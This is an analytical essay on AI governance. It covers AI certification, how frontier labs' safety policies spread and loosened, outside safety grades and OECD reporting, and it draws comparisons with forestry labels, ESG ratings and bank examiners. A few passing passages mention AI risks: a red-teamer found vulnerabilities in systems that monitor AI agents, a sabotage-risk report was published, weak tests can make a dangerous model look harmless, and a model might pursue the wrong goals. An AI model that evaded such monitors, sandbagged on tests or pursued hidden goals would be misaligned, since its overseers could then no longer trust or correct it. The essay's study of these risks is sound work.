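The first is accreditation, in which a separate body assesses whether the certifier is fit to issue certificates. Schellman, the firm that certified Anthropic, is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States. Saxton reports that the British accreditation body UKAS granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to the certifier BSI in January 2026, about two years after the standard came out.

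The second check is a set of standards for certifiers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to firms that certify any management system. *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), iTeh Standards' summary of a newer standard, says the standard adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, with the aim of making the firms competent, consistent and impartial. The addition is sensible, because knowing how to audit a factory's quality records doesn't prepare somebody to audit a credit model. But ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, dates from December 2023, so for at least a year certifiers had no published ISO standard written for this work.

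Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006 mainly guard against incompetent or biased certifiers. They do much less to stop a client from making convenient choices, such as which systems to have certified. A competent and honest auditor could examine the lender's chatbot, find excellent records and issue a valid certificate, while the credit model, which was outside the scope, kept rejecting reliable borrowers.

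Schellman's *ISO Business Policy* describes an independent committee that safeguards its impartiality, and claims that its staff are always independent of clients "in fact and appearance". Outsiders can't easily test that claim, but they can use Schellman's public directory to check for themselves whether a client's certificate is still valid. Knowing how many serious faults each certifier finds in its audits would also help, though a certifier might find few because its clients were well prepared.

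AWS uses Schellman too, but two clients are far too few to tell whether big companies favour a friendly certifier or an experienced one. Even choosing a friendly body need not mean that the product is bad, as Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found for technical standards. It would be more revealing if companies often changed certifiers after a critical audit and then passed easily.

### What a survey could add

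Bowen and Lölfing describe the AI RMF as widely adopted, and so does Dhiman. Wide adoption is plausible, but it doesn't show that companies are choosing the most lenient framework, since they would have good reasons to adopt a free framework from a government agency even if it were much stricter.

A survey could ask companies which frameworks they use and why. The answers would help to show how much customers, regulators and cost affect the choice, especially if the survey's sponsor didn't sell certificates or compliance software. But few managers would tell a pollster that they had picked a framework because it demanded least. They would be more likely to call it "practical" or "flexible", which could mean that it suited the business or that it let them carry on as before. A manager who reports "following" the AI RMF might also mean anything from running a full testing programme to including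 a paragraph in the annual report.

### How to measure leniency directly

The Texas statute shows that a company might gain protection by following a weak framework, and the published certificates show that companies can limit what an auditor examines. We don't know how often companies use these opportunities to avoid stricter rules. None of the evidence from Colorado, Texas or the certificates measures leniency directly.

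Colorado and Texas might have provided a natural experiment, because Colorado's defence had a strictness test and Texas's does not. Researchers could have compared which frameworks similar companies chose in the two states. Noticeably weaker choices in Texas would have been good evidence that companies seek out lenient frameworks, but Colorado repealed its test before anyone could make the comparison.

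Researchers could still study the companies' choices more directly. They would first need a requirement on which two frameworks clearly differ, because a framework can be strict on one subject and lenient on another. Imagine framework A requires lenders to publish their rate of wrongful refusals, and framework B does not. Researchers would estimate the rate at 200 lenders before any of them adopted a framework, since the framework might later change it. Suppose 60 of the 100 lenders with low rates then chose A, but only 25 of the 100 with high rates did.

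That would suggest, but not prove, that lenders avoid a framework that would expose them. The lenders with high rates might be smaller, or might operate in states where nobody asks for framework A. The researchers would have to compare lenders of similar size with similar customers and regulators. If the gap remained, they would check whether the lenders that chose B advertised it as equally demanding. Without that check, the study would show a preference for lenient frameworks, but not framework shopping.

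A study of certificates might be easier, because many of the choices are already documented. Researchers could collect the scope statements of 100 certified companies and compare them with lists of the AI systems each company uses. Suppose each company uses ten systems, two of which make high-stakes decisions, and the average certificate covers four. If companies chose the scope without regard to the stakes, the certificates would cover about 80 of the 200 high-stakes systems. If they covered only 30, companies would appear to be keeping their most sensitive systems away from auditors.

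That result could also have an innocent explanation, since a credit model probably takes longer to prepare for an audit than a chatbot does. The researchers could therefore repeat the comparison when the companies renewed their three-year certificates. If a lender had still left out its credit model by then, preparation time would be a less plausible explanation. The main obstacle would be getting the lists of AI systems, which companies rarely have to publish. A regulator with the power to demand them could do this study more easily than a university.

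## Whether frameworks improve by borrowing from one another

Defenders of variety expect organisations to notice what works elsewhere and copy it. Frontier safety policies are a good test because companies have published and revised them since 2023, and anyone can compare the versions.

When one company borrows from another's framework, its wording may converge, its practice may improve, or its standard may rise, and these results are easy to confuse. Suppose one company promises "robust classifiers" against biological misuse, and a rival puts the same phrase in its own policy. Their wording has converged, but that alone makes nobody safer. The rival's practice improves if its classifiers go from stopping 80 in 100 dangerous requests to stopping 95. Its standard rises if it commits not to release any model whose classifiers stop fewer than 95. A company can make any of these changes without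 the others. In 2026, for example, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards while weakening some of its written promises.

### How the policies spread

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, though Google DeepMind's did not appear until 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

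The frameworks' structure spread further than their vocabulary. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of the 2025 versions, finds similar "bones" in the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But Anthropic refers to "capability thresholds", Google DeepMind to "critical capability levels", and OpenAI to "High" and "Critical" capabilities.

Anthropic was not necessarily the source of all this. METR had introduced the idea of such policies, and companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. Companies subject to the same laws will write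 similar documents even if they never read each other's.

Two more specific features are easier to date. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers. It says some other companies have built similar classifiers, but doesn't name them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and by November OpenAI had begun its own pilot with four outside organisations. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, but Amodei mentions that a White House accord also called for similar steps across the industry.

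Amodei thinks good practices spread between companies through recruitment. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, but he refers only to "practice X" and gives no example that an outsider could check. The mechanism also differs from the one Sabel and Zeitlin describe, in which peers compare results, and a practice that attracts recruits may not reduce risk.

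### What Anthropic changed in its own policy

Anthropic publishes a dated history of its revisions. The last column below is a judgement about each change, not Anthropic's description of it.

| Date and version | Main changes | Does the policy demand more or less? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, 1.0 | Sets capability levels and the safeguards each one requires | First version |
| October 2024, 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of three; wider exception for careless rivals | Less |
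| March 2025, 2.1 | Adds a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes | More |
| May 2025, 2.2 | Security standard no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Less |
| February 2026, 3.0 | Drops the implied promise to pause; adds Risk Reports and a public roadmap | Less on safeguards, more on disclosure |
| Early April 2026, 3.1 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research | About the same |
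| Late April 2026, 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | More |
| May 2026, 3.3 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |

Anthropic loosened several rules at about the time they became burdensome. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval between tests to six months. It said that the delay had improved the tests and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated the stricter safeguards, it narrowed the list of attackers its security had to withstand. The earlier standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

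The closest timing came in 2026, when Anthropic's policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

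Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, although its policy did not strictly require one, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work. Companies also often discover that a rule is badly written only when they first have to apply it. Outsiders can't tell from the revision history alone whether Anthropic had learned that a rule was bad or only that it was inconvenient.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

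The companies have also converged on a way of loosening their promises, which is to make them depend on what rivals do.

| Date | Company | When it could do less |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | In an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | When another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
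| April 2025 | OpenAI | When another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | By default, for the strongest safeguards, unless rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

Anthropic's first exception was so narrow that it would probably never have applied. Williams and Freund describe how the second version widened it to cover any case where a competitor reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards, whether or not a catastrophe was near. Anthropic promised that if it used the exception, it would press the US government to regulate the risk.

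OpenAI added its clause six months later. It reasoned that a rival's unprotected model would raise the danger to everyone, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm than before. To use the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

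These conditions are better than none, but they let the least careful company influence everyone else's standard. Suppose three developers protect their models at levels 4, 3 and 1 on a five-level scale. The first could drop to level 2 and still be more protective than the third, even though the second stayed at 3. The developer that wants the adjustment also decides whether it would raise overall risk.

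The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause when their models approach danger levels, in some cases citing competitors. Its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost" that has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Their criticism is persuasive, because an outsider can't predict what a company will do if its promise depends on what others do. But it doesn't fully answer OpenAI's point. If a dangerous model is already freely available, blocking the same answers in one's own product may protect very few people.

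The timing is consistent with OpenAI borrowing the exception from Anthropic, but doesn't prove it. Both companies faced the same competitors, and either could have thought of it independently. If OpenAI did borrow it, learning from another company lowered a standard.

Anthropic has since added a clause with the opposite effect, promising a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can match them at a similar cost. In the example, the developer at level 3 would try to reach level 4. Williams and Freund would like other companies to adopt this clause. But it may rarely apply, because companies keep the details of their security secret and the most effective safeguards may also be the most expensive.

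### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy stated that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. The April revision added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, a freedom any company already has.

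Anthropic gives several reasons. It had expected the thresholds to be clear enough to help it persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biological tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, yet passing those tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly. The think tank RAND considered its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic thought that making the later safeguards easy to meet would have technically kept its promise but defeated the purpose.

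Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic had an incentive under the old policy not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Critics reply that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the promise. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the rewrite, one critic recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why any other company should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

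Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but came to support it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception for rivals, or drop it openly. They prefer the last. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they value the Risk Reports, which require the company to explain why it went ahead. But they think a pause would have sent a much stronger signal than a published report that the risk is too high. Anthropic could also have kept more unconditional promises that required no cooperation from rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before it releases a very capable model.

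The argument that a company should drop a promise it won't honour is hard to dispute, but doing so still lowers the standard. Journalists and employees at least had a simple question to ask under the old promise.

The leading companies have converged again, replacing the earlier promise with conditional support for a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on rivals in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide. By November, Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, while proposing legal limits on the pace of development. He added that Anthropic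 would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### Evidence that practice improved

The best evidence that a policy can change practice also comes from Anthropic. It says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own rules, and it kept them when it rewrote the policy. Williams and Freund confirm that the rewrite did not weaken any existing safeguards. However, Anthropic later found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which shows that a safeguard can be officially in force but partly missing.

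Anthropic has also published some of its mistakes. In 2024 it disclosed that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model to do its best, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. A test without them can make a dangerous model look harmless. Other companies could read this and check their own tests, which is the kind of learning that defenders of variety have in mind, but it is not clear whether any did.

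Some published goals are much weaker evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of launching ambitious security research projects, and by 2 April it had launched them. It is easy to verify that a project has started, but the project doesn't improve security until it works.

Outside tests are more informative because they can find vulnerabilities that comparing policies cannot. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. The exercise improves practice if Anthropic fixes them, and it helps the rest of the industry if rivals learn enough to look for the same ones.

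### Outside grades

If companies were learning from each other, their outside grades should rise. About twice a year, the Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade AI companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table combines scores from the summer edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) with later results.

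| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | C+ | 2.66 (C+) | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | C+ | 2.28 (C) | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C−) | C | 2.01 (C) | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | D | 1.32 (D+) | +0.26 |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 0.62 (F) | D | 0.88 (D−) | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | D | 0.47 (F) | +0.10 |
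| xAI | 1.23 (D) | D | 0.65 (F) | −0.58 |

Six of the seven scores rose over the year, but the average increased only from 1.40 to 1.47. Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu AI gained more than Anthropic, as we would expect if weaker companies were copying a stronger one. But most of the gains came early. Four of the eight companies in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions received a lower grade in the later edition, and only Meta received a higher grade.

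The editions are not strictly comparable, because in 2026 the institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, which could have lowered a company's grade even if nothing else had changed. Seven reviewers awarded that year's grades, and each was free to choose the weights. They may also have expected more because the models had become more dangerous. A flat grade could therefore hide some improvement, but it is unlikely to hide a large one.

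In the 2026 grades for safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. Zhipu AI and Alibaba, which had published no framework, each received a D−, largely because of the rules Chinese companies already face. xAI, which had published one, received a D. The institute found that the five published frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who decides. The companies may have copied these omissions from one another along with the frameworks' structure.

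Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral, which came last, objects that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights so that customers can add their own controls. These are reasons to be careful with Mistral's ranking, but they matter less for the trend at a company such as OpenAI, since the institute held similar views throughout.

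SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, found even less progress. In its 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and none was rated above "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in October 2024.

The grades themselves might encourage learning. Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies and that more than half of them now answer it. But the winter edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight, and the summer edition's reviewers were still asking for it. The summer reviewers' evidence ended on 3 June 2026, so they could not consider the outside evaluators who began work that autumn.

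### The Hiroshima reports

Frontier safety policies cover a dozen companies. The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD runs for the G7, is open to many more. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they manage AI risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. This framework comes closest to the regular reporting and comparison that Sabel and Zeitlin consider essential.

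Participation is growing slowly. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* counts 25 reports published in 2025 and 31 submitted between June and September 2026, after a simpler version of the questionnaire came out. OECD (2026) had listed more than 50 organisations that pledged to use the new version, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Submissions remain open, so some of the organisations that have not yet submitted a report may just be late.

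The first reports were difficult to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 of them, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described the whole company, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Many reports did not distinguish what the organisation already did from what it planned to do. The reports described safety tests but seldom gave error rates or scores, so readers often could not tell which companies' tests were any good.

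Large developers under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own policies instead. Those links can change, which makes it harder to see whether a company has improved from year to year. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD, and the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings. Companies varied widely in how they identified risks, larger technology firms had more advanced tests, and few had adopted technical tools for marking AI-generated content. Several participants found that writing the report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. These benefits bear directly on accountability, but a company could gain them without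 reading anyone else's report.

Participants also objected strongly to ranking the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty. They have a point, because a company that admitted a weakness would rank below one that concealed it. But without the pressure of comparison, a company has less reason to fix the weakness. Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies would resist closer comparison because it might expose gaps in their practice.

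According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not verify the substance of its answers. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for giving false information or acting inconsistently with its report, but somebody else would usually have to discover the problem first.

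The new questionnaire makes comparison easier because several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. For example, OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use AI agents, and that 20 of those describe specific practices for identifying the risks agents create. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data the agent can reach, rather than the model alone. One of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees, so larger companies can't easily claim that they lack the resources for such an assessment.

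A company that reads this can see what it has been missing, and a customer can ask why, but neither can tell which of the eight assessments catch dangerous behaviour. Three lenders could all tick the same box for testing their models while wrongly refusing 3%, 4% and 6% of reliable borrowers. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures and stating which parts of a report have been independently audited, and by whom.

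## What happened in other industries with competing standards

AI companies have published safety policies only since 2023, so nobody can yet tell whether competing frameworks will raise or lower standards over a decade or more. In other industries, landowners have had rival forestry labels to choose from since the 1990s, several agencies score the same companies on their social and environmental records, and two sets of examiners take turns supervising the same American banks. Researchers in these fields have measured how lenient an overseer is, among other things that nobody has yet measured in AI.

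### Rival labels for timber

In 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro failed to agree on a binding forest treaty. A year later, environmental groups, businesses and social organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets rules for managing forests and lets companies label their wood if they pass an independent audit. Environmental, economic and social interests have equal votes on its rules. The American Forest & Paper Association, a trade body, soon answered with a looser label, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). SFI belongs to an international umbrella group, the PEFC, which by April 2011 covered 60% more land than FSC.

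This made framework shopping easy, and many large timber companies and small landowners did it. But Overdevest and Zeitlin (2012), in *Assembling an Experimentalist Regime*, found that the weaker industry labels became stricter anyway. At first, these labels lacked independent audits, regular revisions and consultation with the people affected. Wherever a rival to FSC appeared, campaigners published detailed comparisons, hoping that buyers would reject it. Retailers and government purchasers, under pressure from the same campaigners, began making their own comparisons. The industry labels then had to justify their rules in public, and they moved closer to FSC on all three points.

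FSC also learned from the comparisons, which showed that PEFC was cheaper for small landowners. Many of these landowners don't harvest every year and found annual audits impractical, so FSC introduced simpler procedures for them and let them seek certification as a group. Some scholars regard changes like these as a weakening under market pressure. Overdevest and Zeitlin reply that a lighter audit may suit a small wood, and that the changes should be judged by the condition of the forest. Zeitlin had helped to develop the theory of experimentalist governance, so he was probably more inclined than most to interpret the changes as learning.

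Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020) compared FSC's American standard with SFI's more systematically in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, covering 48 issues from 2008 to 2016. They argue that scholars had disagreed about whether standards were getting stricter or looser partly because they meant different things by "strict". For clearcutting, the felling of every tree in an area, "strict" could refer to a standard's scope (whether it deals with clearcuts at all), its prescriptiveness (whether it imposes a mandatory requirement) or its performance level (how large a clearcut it permits).

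The scope of FSC's and SFI's standards hardly changed. Both became more prescriptive, FSC's more so, a pattern that Judge-Lord and colleagues call "upwardly divergent". FSC's new requirements were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of SFI's may have benefited them. Competition therefore didn't produce a race to the bottom, but by this measure the weaker label fell further behind the stronger one.

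The two studies differ less than they seem to. Much of the convergence that Overdevest and Zeitlin describe is in how the labels govern themselves and check compliance, whereas Judge-Lord and colleagues looked at which forestry practices the labels require. An industry label can adopt independent audits and still leave out the expensive rules that companies would be most likely to break. An AI company could likewise copy a rival's reporting schedule without copying its safeguards.

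Neither study proves that competition caused the improvement. For example, both labels began to regulate carbon emissions in 2010, but Judge-Lord and colleagues can't tell whether one was reacting to the other or both were reacting to something else. FSC US (2025) has since approved a new version of its standard and attributes the main changes to FSC's international requirements and stakeholder comments.

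Both studies also compare written rules rather than the condition of the forests. *Comparing Certification Standards in the U.S*, which covers FSC, SFI and a third programme, found clear differences in the texts but similar effects on chemical use and the upkeep of streamside vegetation. A stricter document may therefore change less than its writers hope. This problem is probably worse in AI, because an auditor can walk through a forest and measure a clearcut, while AI companies often choose both the test and the passing score.

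### How a second label can do harm

In the badge model, companies gained from a lenient framework because customers couldn't tell it from a strict one. *Competing Environmental Labels*, a 2014 economic model by Fischer and Lyon, finds that an industry label can leave the environment worse off even when customers understand every label perfectly.

In their model, customers will pay more for greener products. Companies differ in how much it costs them to become greener, and each joins whichever label earns it the most, or none. Campaigners set their label's standard to maximize total improvement, while the trade association sets its own to maximize total profit. Under fairly general conditions, campaigners acting alone choose a stricter standard than the trade association would.

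When the industry adds its own, easier label, some companies that had no label adopt it, which helps the environment. Others switch to it from the campaigners' stricter label, which hurts the environment. To see how these effects balance, suppose there are 100 companies, the campaigners' label requires 10 units of improvement and the industry's requires 3.

| Situation | Campaigners' label | Industry label | Total improvement |
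|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' label alone | 40 companies × 10 | None | 400 |
| 20 companies switch and 30 newcomers join | 20 × 10 | 50 × 3 | 350 |
| 10 companies switch and 30 newcomers join | 30 × 10 | 40 × 3 | 420 |
| The same, but campaigners loosen their standard to 9 | 30 × 9 | 40 × 3 | 390 |

Each company that switches to the industry label reduces the environmental benefit by 7 units, and each newcomer adds 3. The label therefore helps only if it attracts more than seven newcomers for every three companies that switch. Even then, the gain can disappear if the campaigners relax their own standard to keep their remaining companies.

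Fischer and Lyon model a case in which companies' costs are spread evenly. When the campaigners' label is the only one, it requires 9 units of improvement and 15.6% of companies join. After the industry introduces a label that requires about 1.5 units, the strict label's share falls to 8.4% of companies and the easier one attracts 42.3%. The average improvement is 1.40 units per company both before and after, so the second label's benefits and harms cancel out.

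With other distributions of costs, the total could rise or fall. It always fell when the campaigners responded by loosening their standard, and sometimes fell even when they tightened it. A second label was more likely to help when the two labels appealed to different companies, such as when a few specialists could meet a strict standard cheaply and most of the industry could not. Once most companies can afford the strict standard, an easier one mainly gives them a reason to do less. Fischer and Lyon therefore suggest that competing labels may be useful early in an industry's life, but fewer may be better later. By the same reasoning, a mild AI framework could do some good if it is meant for small firms that would otherwise follow none, but could do harm if it is aimed at the largest developers.

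In all the model's simulations, the trade association responded to competition by loosening its standard, but in forestry, the industry that inspired the model, the real associations tightened theirs. A likely reason is that the model doesn't include campaigns against the industry label. Fischer and Lyon quote a full-page newspaper advertisement from 2005 in which campaigners compared the timber industry's label to a fox guarding a henhouse, and they suggest adding such campaigns to future models.

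Adding up improvements across companies also makes more sense for pollution than for some AI risks. If one developer releases a model that helps someone start a pandemic, slightly better record-keeping at 50 other companies won't offset the harm.

### Raters who disagree about the same company

Investors can buy ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance record. Several agencies sell them, each using its own method. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies, using data from 2014.

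Correlations between pairs of agencies' ESG ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. (The average of 0.61 that MIT Sloan reports comes from an earlier draft with only five agencies.) Perfect agreement would give a correlation of 1, and credit ratings have a correlation of 0.99. A company in the top tenth of one agency's ESG ratings could be below average in another's.

To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water, lobbying and labour practices. They then divided the disagreement into three parts.

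| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | Both count lobbying and labour practices but disagree about which matters more | 6% |

These shares suggest a limit to what crosswalks between AI frameworks can do. Even a perfect crosswalk deals mainly with scope, meaning which topics each framework covers. It wouldn't make two evaluators use the same test for unfair loan refusals, and differences of that kind cause most of the disagreement in ESG ratings. The comparison is only an analogy, because ESG agencies score companies and AI frameworks usually don't.

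Berg and colleagues also found that an agency's overall view of a company seems to influence its scores in individual categories. An agency that thinks well of a company's environmental record, for example, tends to score the company's treatment of workers more highly too. This "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. An overseer who reports on ten aspects of an AI system may therefore be giving fewer than ten independent judgements.

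None of the disagreement among ESG ratings comes from companies shopping for a friendly agency, because investors, not companies, pay for the ratings. Changing who pays for AI audits would reduce one incentive for leniency, but the auditors might still contradict one another. Conflicting ratings also weaken a company's incentive to improve, since it can't tell which changes the market will reward. Its managers may aim for a good score from one agency instead.

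Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every ESG rating agency use the same method. They think it would lock in an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage anyone from developing a better one. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) prefers to standardise what companies disclose and leave the agencies free to interpret it. He expects the agencies to keep disagreeing because ESG has no single measurable outcome, whereas a credit rating predicts whether a borrower will default.

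Evaluators can check their judgments against outcomes more easily for some AI risks than for others. Researchers can eventually estimate how many reliable borrowers a lender refuses, so evaluators of credit models should be able to agree more closely over time. Evaluators of catastrophic misuse will have a harder time agreeing, because nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right.

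### Two examiners for the same bank

An overseer's leniency is hard to measure because lenient overseers may have different clients from strict ones. Suppose the banks that one agency supervises get better ratings than another agency's banks. The first agency may be more lenient, or its banks may be sounder. Weak banks might also seek out the more lenient agency, which would make its ratings look stricter than they are.

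American law provides a way around this problem. A bank chartered by a state has two supervisors, the state's own and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They take turns examining the bank, every 12 or 18 months, and use the same rating scale. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, used this rotation to compare state and federal supervisors. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010.

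Suppose a bank gets a 2 from the state, a 3 from the federal examiner a year later (a higher number is worse), then another 2 from the state and another 3 from the federal examiner. One bank's condition could happen to change on that schedule, but if ratings at many banks worsen when federal examiners arrive and recover when they leave, the examiners are the likely cause. The comparison is within each bank, so lasting differences between banks cancel out. Because the law fixes the timing, federal examiners don't come just because a bank is in trouble. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the same rotation to study the financial crisis, and a statistical check supported treating the assignment of examiners as close to random.

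Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners raised ratings more often, which undid some of the federal downgrades. Banks also reported more bad loans when a federal examiner was in charge. These differences seem to have mattered, because banks whose state supervisors were more lenient than their federal ones were more likely to get into severe distress later.

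In an early version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues attributed part of the gap to industry influence over the regulators. By the 2013 version, they had found no support for corruption, including the theory that examiners are lenient with banks they hope to work for. They pointed instead to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. An AI overseer could thus be lenient without being corrupt, perhaps because it has too few engineers or because its region depends on the company's jobs.

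Both supervisors applied identical rules, so the number of frameworks did not cause this leniency. Even if every AI company followed one framework, some auditors would presumably still be more lenient than others. The study also complicates the argument for redundancy, because a second examiner can catch what the first one missed but can also reverse a correct warning.

This evidence is hard to apply to AI mainly because a bank can't refuse an examiner, while a company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires its own certifier. But accreditation bodies could use the same method by assigning two certifiers to alternate the annual audits of the same 200 companies. They would soon learn whether one certifier found half as many faults as the other, which customers currently have no good way to find out.

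### The conditions that seem to matter

Of these cases, only forestry has a record of competing standards becoming stricter. There, outsiders could see how the standards differed, critics pointed out the differences, buyers cared about them, and, from 2008, laws set a minimum. These four conditions overlapped, so nobody can say how much each one contributed, and their relevance to AI is only a reasonable guess.

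The differences between AI frameworks are only partly visible. The forestry labels published their rules, and FSC makes its auditors publish summaries of what they find. The leading AI companies also publish their safety policies, but outsiders often can't see the test results or which systems a certificate covers. The ESG evidence suggests that publishing more policies won't help much while each company measures its risks in its own way. Customers who never read the rules may still be able to use the sponsor as a guide. LSE Business Review (2018) describes a study of 352 environmental labels in which the type of sponsor, such as a trade association or an independent group, was a useful clue to how strong the rules were. For an AI framework, customers could start by asking whether the company wrote it for itself.

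AI best meets the condition of having outside critics, since several organisations, including METR and the Future of Life Institute, compare or grade the companies' policies. But the average grade the institute gave barely rose in a year, so criticism alone doesn't seem to achieve much. The forestry campaigners were effective largely because they could embarrass a retailer, which could then put pressure on its suppliers.

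A legal minimum stops competitors from going below it but gives them no reason to exceed it. In 2008 the United States made it a crime to trade in wood harvested illegally abroad, and in 2010 the EU required companies to check for such wood before selling timber. The US and EU together accounted for most of the world's timber market. SFI revised its rules to include the American law's requirements, so some of the tightening that Judge-Lord and colleagues measured may have been due to legislation rather than competition. Zeitlin and Overdevest (2021), in *Experimentalist interactions*, argue that the EU's timber programme went on to reinforce other public measures against illegal logging. AI has a partial legal minimum, since only some of the EU AI Act's duties apply yet. The bank study showed that even a common minimum can be lower in practice where examiners are lenient.

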